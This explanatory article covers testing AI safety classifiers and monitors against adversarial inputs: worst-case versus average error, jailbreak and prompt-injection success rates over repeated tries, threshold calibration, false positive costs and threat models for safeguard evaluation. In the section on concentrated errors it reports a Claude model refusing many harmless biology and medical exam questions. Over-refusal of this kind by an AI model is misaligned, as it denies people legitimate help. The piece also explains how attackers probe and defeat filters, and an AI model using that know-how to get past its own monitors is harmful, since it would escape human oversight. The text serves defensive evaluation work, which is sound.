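# Testing AI classifiers and monitors against inputs made to defeat them

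## Average-case and worst-case performance

A classifier is a model that assigns an input or output to a category such as "harmful" or "harmless". Companies that offer AI systems to the public use classifiers to filter what users type before it reaches the language model, and may also filter the model's answers before users see them. A monitor is a classifier or reviewing model that watches a running AI system, which may be a chat assistant or a program that works on its own for hours, sending emails and changing files. When a monitor judges an action harmful, it may block the action at once or pass it to a person for review. A classifier or monitor can have a very different error rate on inputs from people trying to get past it than on inputs from ordinary users.

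Most classifiers give each item a score that rises with the evidence of harm. They flag items that score above a threshold chosen by the operator and let the rest through. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items let through.

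Any classifier threshold trades false negatives against false positives, and operators usually choose one based on real traffic. Spam filters were doing this long before chat assistants existed. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tested a filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. For each word in a message, the filter added the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so "sale" raised the score and a word typical of linguists lowered it. At the lowest of three thresholds, the filter missed 94 spam messages, a false negative rate of 19.5%, and flagged 2 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 0.08%. The researchers then weighted the loss of a legitimate message a hundred times as heavily, which raised the threshold, and the filter missed 165 spam messages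 and flagged 1 legitimate one.

### Two early experiments

All of those figures describe mail whose senders had not reacted to the filter. Dalvi and colleagues then treated filtering as a game between the filter and a sender who knows how it works and can add up to twenty words to each spam message. The number of spam messages the filter missed rose from 94 to 481, which was all of the spam. False positives stayed at 2 because the legitimate mail had not changed, so an operator who watched only for complaints about lost messages would not have noticed the failure.

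The researchers also built a filter that anticipated this sender, which brought missed spam back down to 93 messages with no false positives. They assumed the sender would follow exactly the predicted strategy. When the two sides kept taking turns, they never reached a stable outcome, because words that helped the sender in one round helped the filter detect spam in the next, then became useful to the sender again.

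Nine years later, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same gap in neural networks that classify images (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They trained small networks to read handwritten digits, and one network misread 2% of ordinary test images. For each test image, they then searched for a small change to the pixels that would make the network misread it, and they found one every time. The average change was about 0.06 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size produced an error rate of only 2.2%. The researchers suggested that the failing images lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability, which are close to practically every ordinary image but hard to hit by random sampling.

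Both results are out of date as measurements of particular systems, but later work shows the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences for language models, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their methods to each defence, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

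### Adversarial, hard and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody generated or selected because it makes the system under test fail. Classifiers also get many natural inputs wrong, meaning inputs that arose in ordinary use. Some are hard to classify because they resemble inputs from another class, as when a nurse's question about a lethal dose reads much like a poisoner's. Others are unfamiliar, such as slang that the training data hardly covered. Errors on natural inputs count toward average-case performance because nobody chose those inputs to make the classifier fail.

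Dalvi and colleagues distinguished adversarial changes from ordinary drift, which also happens over time but is not a function of the classifier. To test the difference, they took the filter trained on the linguistics list and ran it on a separate collection of mail about conferences and jobs. It did only marginally worse than a filter trained on that collection, whereas twenty chosen words per message had made it fail completely.

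How hard an input looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a classifier will get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to some images of digits that a person can barely read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, even though they looked almost normal.

The same message can be natural input if a user happens to write it, or adversarial input if a tester selects it because the filter misses it. When a filter makes errors on natural input from an unfamiliar source, training it on more data from that source usually fixes them, but an attacker will respond to the retrained filter by looking for another gap.

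### The two quantities

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its true category and $\mathcal{D}$ for the natural data that supply the pairs $(x, y)$. A loss $\ell$ puts a number on each verdict, in the simplest case 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The average-case error is

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,\big].$$

Average-case loss is the mean loss on items drawn from natural data. If the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for an error, this mean is the share of ordinary items that the classifier gets wrong.

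For the worst case, let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for $x$, including $x$ itself. Then

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big].$$

To calculate worst-case error, one finds the permitted substitute with the highest loss for each item, then averages those losses over all items. If the loss is either 0 or 1, the result is the share of items for which at least one permitted substitute causes an error. For example, if the items are harmful requests and the substitutes are rewordings, it is the share of requests with at least one rewording that the filter lets through. Worst-case error is never lower than average-case error on the same items.

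*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trains models to minimize the average, over the data, of the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing each input within set limits. This average has become a common definition of robustness. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) starts from a stricter measure, the highest loss over all possible inputs. This measure suits settings where a single failure is a catastrophe. It is nearly useless for evaluating filters if the loss is 0 or 1, because it equals 1 if the filter errs on any input.

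The worst-case figure depends on $A(x)$, the set of permitted inputs. For images, researchers usually let the attacker change the pixels by at most some amount $\varepsilon$, and even then the choice of $\varepsilon$ can decide which defence looks best. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked image defences at several values of $\varepsilon$ and found that 17 of them moved by five places or more on one standard set of small photographs. Text has no natural equivalent of $\varepsilon$. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that researchers almost always let someone attacking a language model write anything. This permits some trivial attacks, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker has just supplied. A worst-case figure for a text filter therefore means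 little without a statement of which inputs are permitted.

### Why a measured attack success rate is a lower bound

A tester can easily estimate average performance by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand natural items and taking the mean. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that sampling does not work for the worst case, giving the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, and will most likely report that the system never fails.

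So the tester has to search, using an attack: a procedure $a$ that takes an item and returns the most damaging substitute it can find. Whatever it returns is a member of $A(x)$, and its loss cannot exceed the maximum over $A(x)$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell(f(a(x)), y)\,\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{worst}}(f).$$

A test measures, for instance, the share of attacked requests that got through, but the evaluator would like to know the share that would get through if the attack always found the worst input. Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain that an attack has found it. An ordinary test error is right on average, though too high in some samples and too low in others. Apart from sampling noise, the measured attack success rate can only be too low, and Uesato and colleagues call it "biased downwards". They named the gap the model's obscurity to that attack,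 and it can be close to 100 percentage points. With a stronger search, they cut the accuracy of several published image defences to near zero. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from a low attack success rate alone whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak.

The inequality is guaranteed only if the successes are real. If the grader (the person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded) counts harmless answers as harmful, the measured rate can exceed the true one. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

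A tester with several attacks can tighten the bound without running more of them. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues for taking the maximum for each item before averaging, as the formula does, instead of following the common practice of reporting the success rate of the best single attack. If each of ten attacks defeats the filter on a different tenth of the requests, the best single attack has a success rate of 10%, but the proper figure is 100% because every request is defeated by one of the ten.

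### Repeated tries

Between one ordinary input and an unlimited search stands the attacker who may try $n$ times. Suppose that a filter misses 0.1% of independent rewordings of a harmful request. In average-case terms that is a very good filter. The attacker fails on all $n$ tries with probability $0.999^n$, and so gets through at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}.$$

An attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one rewording past the filter in 1,000 tries, and about a 99% chance in 5,000. The chance reaches 50% after 693 tries. To limit an attacker with 5,000 tries to a 5% chance, the operator would need a filter that misses about one rewording in 100,000, which is a hundredth of the miss rate that already looked very good.

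"Attack success rate" may refer to the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely for the same system. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent) that succeeds on 1% of attempts. With 90 attempts per request, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although each attempt still has a 1% chance of succeeding.

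The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from any of them, but real attackers do learn. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the spammer had full knowledge of the filter from the start. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and showed that an attacker without that knowledge can learn enough about a simple spam classifier to construct attacks on it. Such learning can greatly change the result. At a constant 0.1% chance per try, at least one of 500 tries succeeds 39% of the time. If the chance starts at 0.1% and doubles after every hundred tries, the figure is 96%.

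Real misses also cluster on certain requests, which helps the defender when an attacker wants a single request answered. If the miss rate $p$ varies between requests, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries on a randomly drawn request is $1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n]$. This is never higher than the simple formula's result for the average $p$. Suppose a filter catches every rewording of 99 out of 100 harmful requests and misses one in ten rewordings of the other. Its average miss rate is again 0.1%, but an attacker who wants one request, drawn at random from the hundred, succeeds within 1,000 tries about 1% of the time, compared with 63% under the simple formula.

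Published figures for Anthropic's Claude models show the effect. They measure how well the models themselves, with no separate filter, resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives numbers for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) covers two later models. The last column applies the independence formula to each single-try rate.

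| Model | Success at 1 try | Tries allowed | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | practically 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

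The test conditions differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In every row, the measured figure is lower than the figure calculated by assuming independent tries. The gap is less than 5 percentage points at 10 or 15 tries, about 36 points at 100 tries on Opus 4.5, and about 21 points at 200 tries on Opus 4.6. Some targets remained unbroken after repeated tries, regardless of what the attackers learned from earlier ones.

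This gives an operator only limited reassurance, because the benefit depends on the attacker wanting one fixed thing. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes repeated tries on one request from tries that each draw a fresh request at random, where every try has the same average chance of success. In the example of the hundred requests, an attacker who would accept any of them and spreads 1,000 tries over them at random again has a 63% chance of success. An attacker who knows which request is weak needs about ten tries.

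## Measuring errors and running costs on ordinary data

A classifier that blocks every message would stop every attack but make the product unusable. An evaluator therefore needs to report both how well a classifier withstands attacks and how it affects ordinary users at the same settings. To measure the effect on ordinary users, the evaluator samples and labels ordinary traffic, fixes the threshold, and runs the classifier on live traffic, recording what it flags, how long it takes and how much computation it uses.

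Harmless items also help explain a failure. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that two text-only filters blocked none of 100 harmful requests in one channel. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests there, so their verdict did not depend on the input, which the harmful requests alone could not have shown. The paper subtracts the share of harmless requests blocked from the share of harmful requests blocked. The difference is zero for a filter that blocks nothing or everything.

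### Sampling and labelling

The sample should come from the traffic the classifier will process, so that it has the same languages, subjects and conversation lengths. Evaluators without access to such traffic often use WildChat, a public collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT.

Labellers need a written policy on what counts as harmful, because a new policy changes the error rate even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful items from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because a policy change now lets users have its model Claude Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities.

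Ordinary traffic is poorly suited to measuring the false negative rate because harmful exchanges can be very rare. If one exchange (a user's message with the model's answer) in a million is harmful, someone who labelled 100,000 randomly chosen exchanges would have less than a 10% chance of finding even one harmful exchange. To measure the false negative rate, the evaluator has to write or gather a separate set of harmful items. Ordinary traffic can be used to measure the false positive rate. When harm is this rare, that rate is almost the same as the share of all traffic flagged.

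Measuring a low error rate precisely takes a large sample. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% flags an average of five in every 10,000 harmless exchanges. A tester who saw five flags in a sample of that size could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate lies between about 0.016% and 0.12%. With 500 flags in a million exchanges, the range narrows to about 0.046% to 0.055%.

### Setting the threshold

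To calibrate a classifier, the evaluator chooses a target false positive rate $\alpha$ and reads the threshold off the scores of $n$ harmless items. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which tests a detector of network attacks, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 299 harmless items and a 1% target, $k$ is 297, so the threshold is the third-highest score. A new harmless item from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the combined ranking. Three of those places are above the threshold, so the item has a 3 in 300, or 1%, chance of scoring above it.

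The guarantee covers one decision per item, and in *SwarmReconGuard* an item is a whole stream of requests. Error rates per message and per conversation are not directly comparable. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges and its errors are independent, a user with 20 exchanges in a session has about a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

The threshold also varies by chance, because it depends on the few harmless items with the highest scores. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) calibrated a detector of hidden marks in AI output to a nominal 5% false positive rate, using 20 random splits of the data. The rate on held-out items averaged 4.84% but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%. As a rule of thumb, if $m$ calibration items score above the threshold, the true rate typically differs from the target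 by a fraction $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the target, or about a third for ten items and a tenth for a hundred. Setting a 0.1% rate to within a tenth of its value therefore takes about 100,000 harmless items.

An evaluator who relies on public data should repeat the calibration on a second source, because a larger sample doesn't help if its source is unrepresentative. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. Karne then recalibrated them on harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of real conversations, and the results held.

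Thresholds can also become outdated. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of its text, so updating the language model changes the numbers the probe receives. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps each probe's threshold fixed through such updates and counts the probe as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. AUROC, a common summary score, can miss this damage because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. If an update raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but the probe would flag more harmless items.

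### Comparing systems at one false positive rate

Lowering a system's threshold can make it look more robust, but the system will also flag more inputs from harmless users. A comparison of two systems is therefore fair only if both flag the same share of the same harmless data.

Karne's results show how much unequal false positive rates can distort a comparison between monitors. At a 1% false positive rate, the best single monitor let through 153 of 344 harmful requests that the protected model would answer. The best pair of monitors, which flagged a request whenever either member did, let through 108. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When set to that rate, the best single monitor let through 116, which reduced the pair's advantage from 45 requests to 8.

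Some classifiers can't be set to a chosen false positive rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons in text before giving its verdict were at zero or one, which left almost no scores in between where a threshold could go. Held to a 1% false positive rate, the guard kept only about 10% of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches. To compare a system that gives only fixed verdicts with an adjustable one, an evaluator can measure the first system's false positive rate and set the second to match.

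### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the operator runs a classifier on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this with Anthropic's filters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and recorded a flag rate of 0.05%. Operators can also use live traffic to correct a calibration made on public data. One of their earlier classifiers, which they had set to refuse 0.1% of the public WildChat dataset, refused only 0.038% of live traffic.

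A shadow deployment takes no action against flagged users, so it cannot show how they would react to a block, for instance by rewording the request and triggering the classifier again. The results also depend on the dates, since a month that includes the Christmas holidays probably contains less coursework than a month in term.

The operator should also record the computation used. Many systems are cascades, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive stage costs $c_2$, and the cheap stage passes on a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is

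$$c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

Suppose the cheap stage costs a third as much as the expensive one and passes on 10% of exchanges. The average cost is then 0.43 times that of running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap stage accounts for 77% of this average, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report for one of their cascades. A test set made up of attacks would overstate the cost, because the cheap stage would pass most of them on. If it passed on all of them, the average would be 1.33 times that of running the expensive classifier alone, or about three times the cost on ordinary traffic.

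Averages are less useful for delay. In the shadow deployment, the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive second stage. If those exchanges are the slowest, the median delay doesn't reflect the second stage at all, and the 95th percentile only just includes it. An operator should also record the slowest 1%, and measure the wait for both the first word and the full answer.

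### When almost every flag is wrong

The table assumes a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 10 of them harmful, and a classifier that catches all 10. It compares the 0.05% flag rate from the shadow deployment with the 0.38% rate of an older Anthropic system. The last row also assumes that a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag and works eight hours a day.

| | 0.05% flagged | 0.38% flagged |
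|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 4,990 | 37,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.2% | 0.026% |
| Reviewers needed | 21 | 158 |

Even if the classifier caught every harmful exchange, only one flag in 500 would be right at the lower rate. For half of the flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless exchange in a million.

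A classifier like this can still be worth using to block exchanges automatically. At the lower rate, it refuses 499 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops. That is worthwhile if one harmful answer would do more damage than 499 mistaken refusals, which is plausible for an answer that helps someone make a biological weapon but not for a rude joke. Operators can also make blocking less disruptive. According to Anthropic's support site, when safeguards stop a request to Claude Fable 5, the user may get an answer from a less capable model instead.

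Human review is harder to justify at these rates. A reviewer who reads 240 flags a day would see a harmful exchange about once every two days, and would soon expect every flag to be false. An attacker could also hide a real attack among harmless messages written to trigger the classifier. An operator can send reviewers only the highest-scoring exchanges, or have a more accurate classifier check the flags first. Grouping flags by account may also help, because an attacker who keeps trying will probably be flagged several times, while mistaken flags are spread across more accounts. A single flag is almost certainly a mistake, so it doesn't justify suspending an account.

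### Errors concentrated in small groups

Suppose that biology students send 1% of a service's messages and the classifier blocks 4% of theirs, but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 4\% + 0.99 \times 0.01\% \approx 0.05\%.$$

The operator sees an excellent average, while students lose one message in 25.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's guardrails triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, as reported in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026). *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on standard medical questions and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. The model refused 222 of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, or 17.4%. Step 1, the part of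 the exam that covers basic science, accounted for 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones, so the model refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. On a set of rare-disease cases, it refused 1,115 of 1,122, while two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none.

Okonkwo and colleagues asked each question once and could not see inside the system, so they don't claim to know which safeguard caused the refusals. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. By August it had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from and retrained it. In Anthropic's own testing, this cut the number of biology requests diverted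 to a weaker model by about 85%.

Evaluators can find such groups before launch by testing harmless near-misses, items that share words or subject matter with harmful ones. XSTest, a public set with 250 safe prompts, and OR-Bench serve this purpose. A small pseudonymous test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 9 on college chemistry, 8 on college medicine and 11 on virology. They blocked none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Even with so few questions, the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance, though the difference between high-school biology and virology could be.

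Near-misses can also reveal differences between classifiers that perform similarly on ordinary data. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two larger classifiers to the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The evaluator should report near-miss results by subject and separately from the overall rate, because these results depend on how difficult the chosen items are. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, one filter's block rate for harmful requests was 85 percentage points higher than for ordinary harmless requests, but only 23 points higher than for difficult harmless ones.

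### Ten guardrail models on familiar and new prompts

Teams may be tempted to use published scores instead of doing this work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten freely available guardrail models, which are classifiers built from language models, on 1,445 prompts. Public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless conversation supplied 1,300 of the prompts. The other 145 were new, and many of them set a request in a business or research context. Each model judged each prompt once, and its accuracy was the share it classified correctly.

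Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest overall accuracy of the nine models in Young's comparison, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts but 33.8% on the new ones. All nine models did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

Part of that fall comes from the different mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were, so a model that passes nearly everything does far better on the public set. Young's totals for harmful and harmless prompts can be used to separate this effect from the rest of the fall. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those totals, and the ranges cover every possible result on the 10 harmless new prompts.

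| Model | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8.8% | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 8.2% | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 12.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 34.3% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
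| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 2.7% | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in both the public and the new set, so the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts accounts for essentially all of its 26-point fall in accuracy. The three models with the best public scores did perform worse on the new set, catching at most about half of its harmful prompts, compared with more than 80% of the public ones.

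Young suggests that these models may have been trained on the public prompts or similar ones, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also worded less plainly, and some of the labels are debatable. Young scored most prompts in one category as harmful, and that category includes a customer asking for a late refund because a grandmother has died. A filter built to stop dangerous requests doesn't need to flag that. Even when two annotators agree closely on such labels, the labels may not match the filter's purpose.

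The models also had very different false positive rates, from 0.6% to 35.9%, so the accuracy ranking doesn't compare them on equal terms. Young found that the smaller LlamaGuard-3-1B beat LlamaGuard-3-8B overall and took this as evidence that larger models may not be better at the task. But the smaller model flagged 35.9% of harmless prompts and the larger one 2.7%, so a difference in thresholds could explain the result. None of the ten had a false positive rate close to those Anthropic reports for live traffic. On the imaginary service with 10 million exchanges a day, Qwen3Guard-8B's rate of 8.8% would produce about 880,000 false flags daily.

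Details of the set-up also changed the scores. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the prompt template. Two other models answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. An evaluator should therefore test the exact configuration that will run in production, decide beforehand how to count responses that give no verdict, and write some new test prompts and keep them unpublished.

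## Defining the attacker, the failure and the grader

Tests on ordinary data show how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless users. To learn how well it resists someone trying to get past it, the evaluator has to attack it. The attack success rate depends heavily on who the attacker is, what counts as a failure, and how the grader recognises one. The evaluator should write down these three definitions before running any attack, because someone who settles them afterwards can unintentionally choose the ones that produce the result they prefer.

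### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. The goal determines how often the defenses must fail for the attacker to succeed. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs correct answers to many questions, whereas a thief who hides instructions in an email may only need an AI assistant to forward one file.

The attacker's access determines which attacks are possible. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. The table shows what each level means for a classifier, with illustrative examples in the last column. A gradient shows the attacker how a small change to the input would change the score.

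| Access | What the attacker sees | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Full internals | Weights, internal states and gradients | Anyone, if the classifier is free to download |
| Scores | A number for each input | A customer of a moderation service that returns scores |
| Decisions only | A block or an answer | An ordinary user of a chat assistant |

The operator's choice of classifier can determine how much access an attacker has. If the operator uses a freely available guardrail model, such as one of the ten that Young tested, an attacker can study a copy in private, even if the operator's service shows only decisions.

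An evaluator may give testers more access than a real attacker would have, because a test lasts for weeks and a deployed classifier may face attackers for years. If the classifier withstands these testers, it will probably withstand outsiders of similar skill. If the testers defeat it, the evaluator still has to find out whether an outsider could have done so with less access.

The threat model also needs to cover the attacker's skill and time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, compares two systems released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one system, while experts spent over 7 hours developing a new one for the other. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, so a requirement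 about novices needs its own test or a stated assumption about how much slower they are than experts.

Testers may have help or incentives that attackers lack. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties with maximum payouts of $25,000 to $35,000 for their tests of Anthropic's classifiers, and in later rounds gave participants practice questions with the marking rubrics. A real attacker has no rubric and may be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, but an attacker with a government's backing could spend far more than $35,000. The threat model should also specify whether the operator bans accounts after repeated flags, because a tester whose account stays open can make many more tries than an attacker who has to keep opening new ones.

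### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. In the first of its five steps, developers state what their safeguards must achieve. For example, they can turn a usage policy's ban on cyberattacks into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from using the model for them. The institute recommends that this statement also include a threat model, which describes the attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.

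Those additions make the requirement testable. They replace the untestable claim that a chat assistant "prevents biological misuse" with the claim that a person with one account, 100 hours and no laboratory training cannot get detailed answers to most of a fixed set of dangerous questions.

The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use, which the institute sorts into three kinds. System safeguards, such as a classifier on a model's answers, stop someone who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as an identity check, keep attackers out altogether. Maintenance safeguards, such as a programme for finding and fixing new jailbreaks, keep the others effective over time. Measures against theft of the model are outside the scope. Developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties involved, but testers can't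 design an attack for a component they don't know about, so the threat model should record what the testers knew.

The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The institute lists red teaming of the whole system or of single components, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. It wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence. These kinds of evidence do not deserve equal weight. Nasr and colleagues broke a set of defences, and developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. Those rates came from fixed datasets or from weak attacks that were not tailored to the defence.

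The fourth step is to plan more tests after launch, because a safeguard that was sufficient at launch may fail against newer jailbreaks. The plan might include a new test every few months and whenever the developer updates the model or someone publishes a new kind of attack.

In the last step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. The institute suggests showing the justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. Under this process, the developer sets the threshold for passing. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* later addressed which thresholds to set, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

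### How large a budget to assume

Researchers disagree about how much computing power a threat model should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume a large amount because they want to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They follow a computer security convention that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the limits of one attacker. They accept that some real mechanisms are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but they would not count a defence among these if a cluster of GPUs could break it in 24 hours.

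In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) reply that real attackers have finite budgets and choose attacks worth the cost. They imagine an attacker asking two models for an article that defames a public figure. The first writes it immediately, and the second refuses nine times before giving in on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break. They think defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than to achieve perfect robustness.

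Assuming that the attacker has ample resources helps an evaluator find out whether any attack can defeat the defence, which is the right question if a developer claims to have solved prompt injection. The approach of Ehghaghi and colleagues helps identify which attackers would consider the attack worthwhile, which matters more to an operator choosing between two imperfect filters. A filter that an attacker with a GPU cluster can break in a day may still stop nearly everyone who would casually misuse the service.

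The argument from cost is weaker when attackers can share what they find. If a search costs $20,000 and a thousand people use the resulting jailbreak, the cost is $20 each. The attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured also took too little time to deter anyone. They attacked open models with at most 8 billion parameters, using up to ten queries per request. Their slowest attack, which used gradients, took roughly 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The two faster attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request. These differences are useful for comparing attacks, but the time an attack takes is a plausible deterrent only on much better defended systems, such as the one that took the AI Security Institute's experts over 7 hours.

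An evaluator can address both questions in one test by giving the testers a generous budget and recording what each success cost.

### One bad answer or a universal jailbreak

The attacker's goal should also determine what counts as a failure. If an AI assistant has access to a company's files, a single undetected theft may do all the harm, so the evaluator should count every harmful action that the monitor lets through. For weapons development, evaluators usually look for universal jailbreaks, because someone attempting a long technical project would need help with many steps and would not want to find a new jailbreak for each one.

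A universal jailbreak is universal only within a domain, so the choice of domain affects the result. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says their team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak a model for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about 10 minutes to jailbreak the same model for other harmful categories. Either figure alone would give a misleading picture of the model. The AI Security Institute has seen the same unevenness in its own tests and says a likely reason is that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one category of request.

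### One component or the whole pipeline

The evaluator also has to decide whether to test a component by itself or the whole system that people will use. The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) defines a model as the trained neural network, and a system as that network plus a user interface, data pipelines, safety filters and a deployment context. When an attacker's input gets past a filter, the filter has failed, but the system has not failed if the model then refuses to answer.

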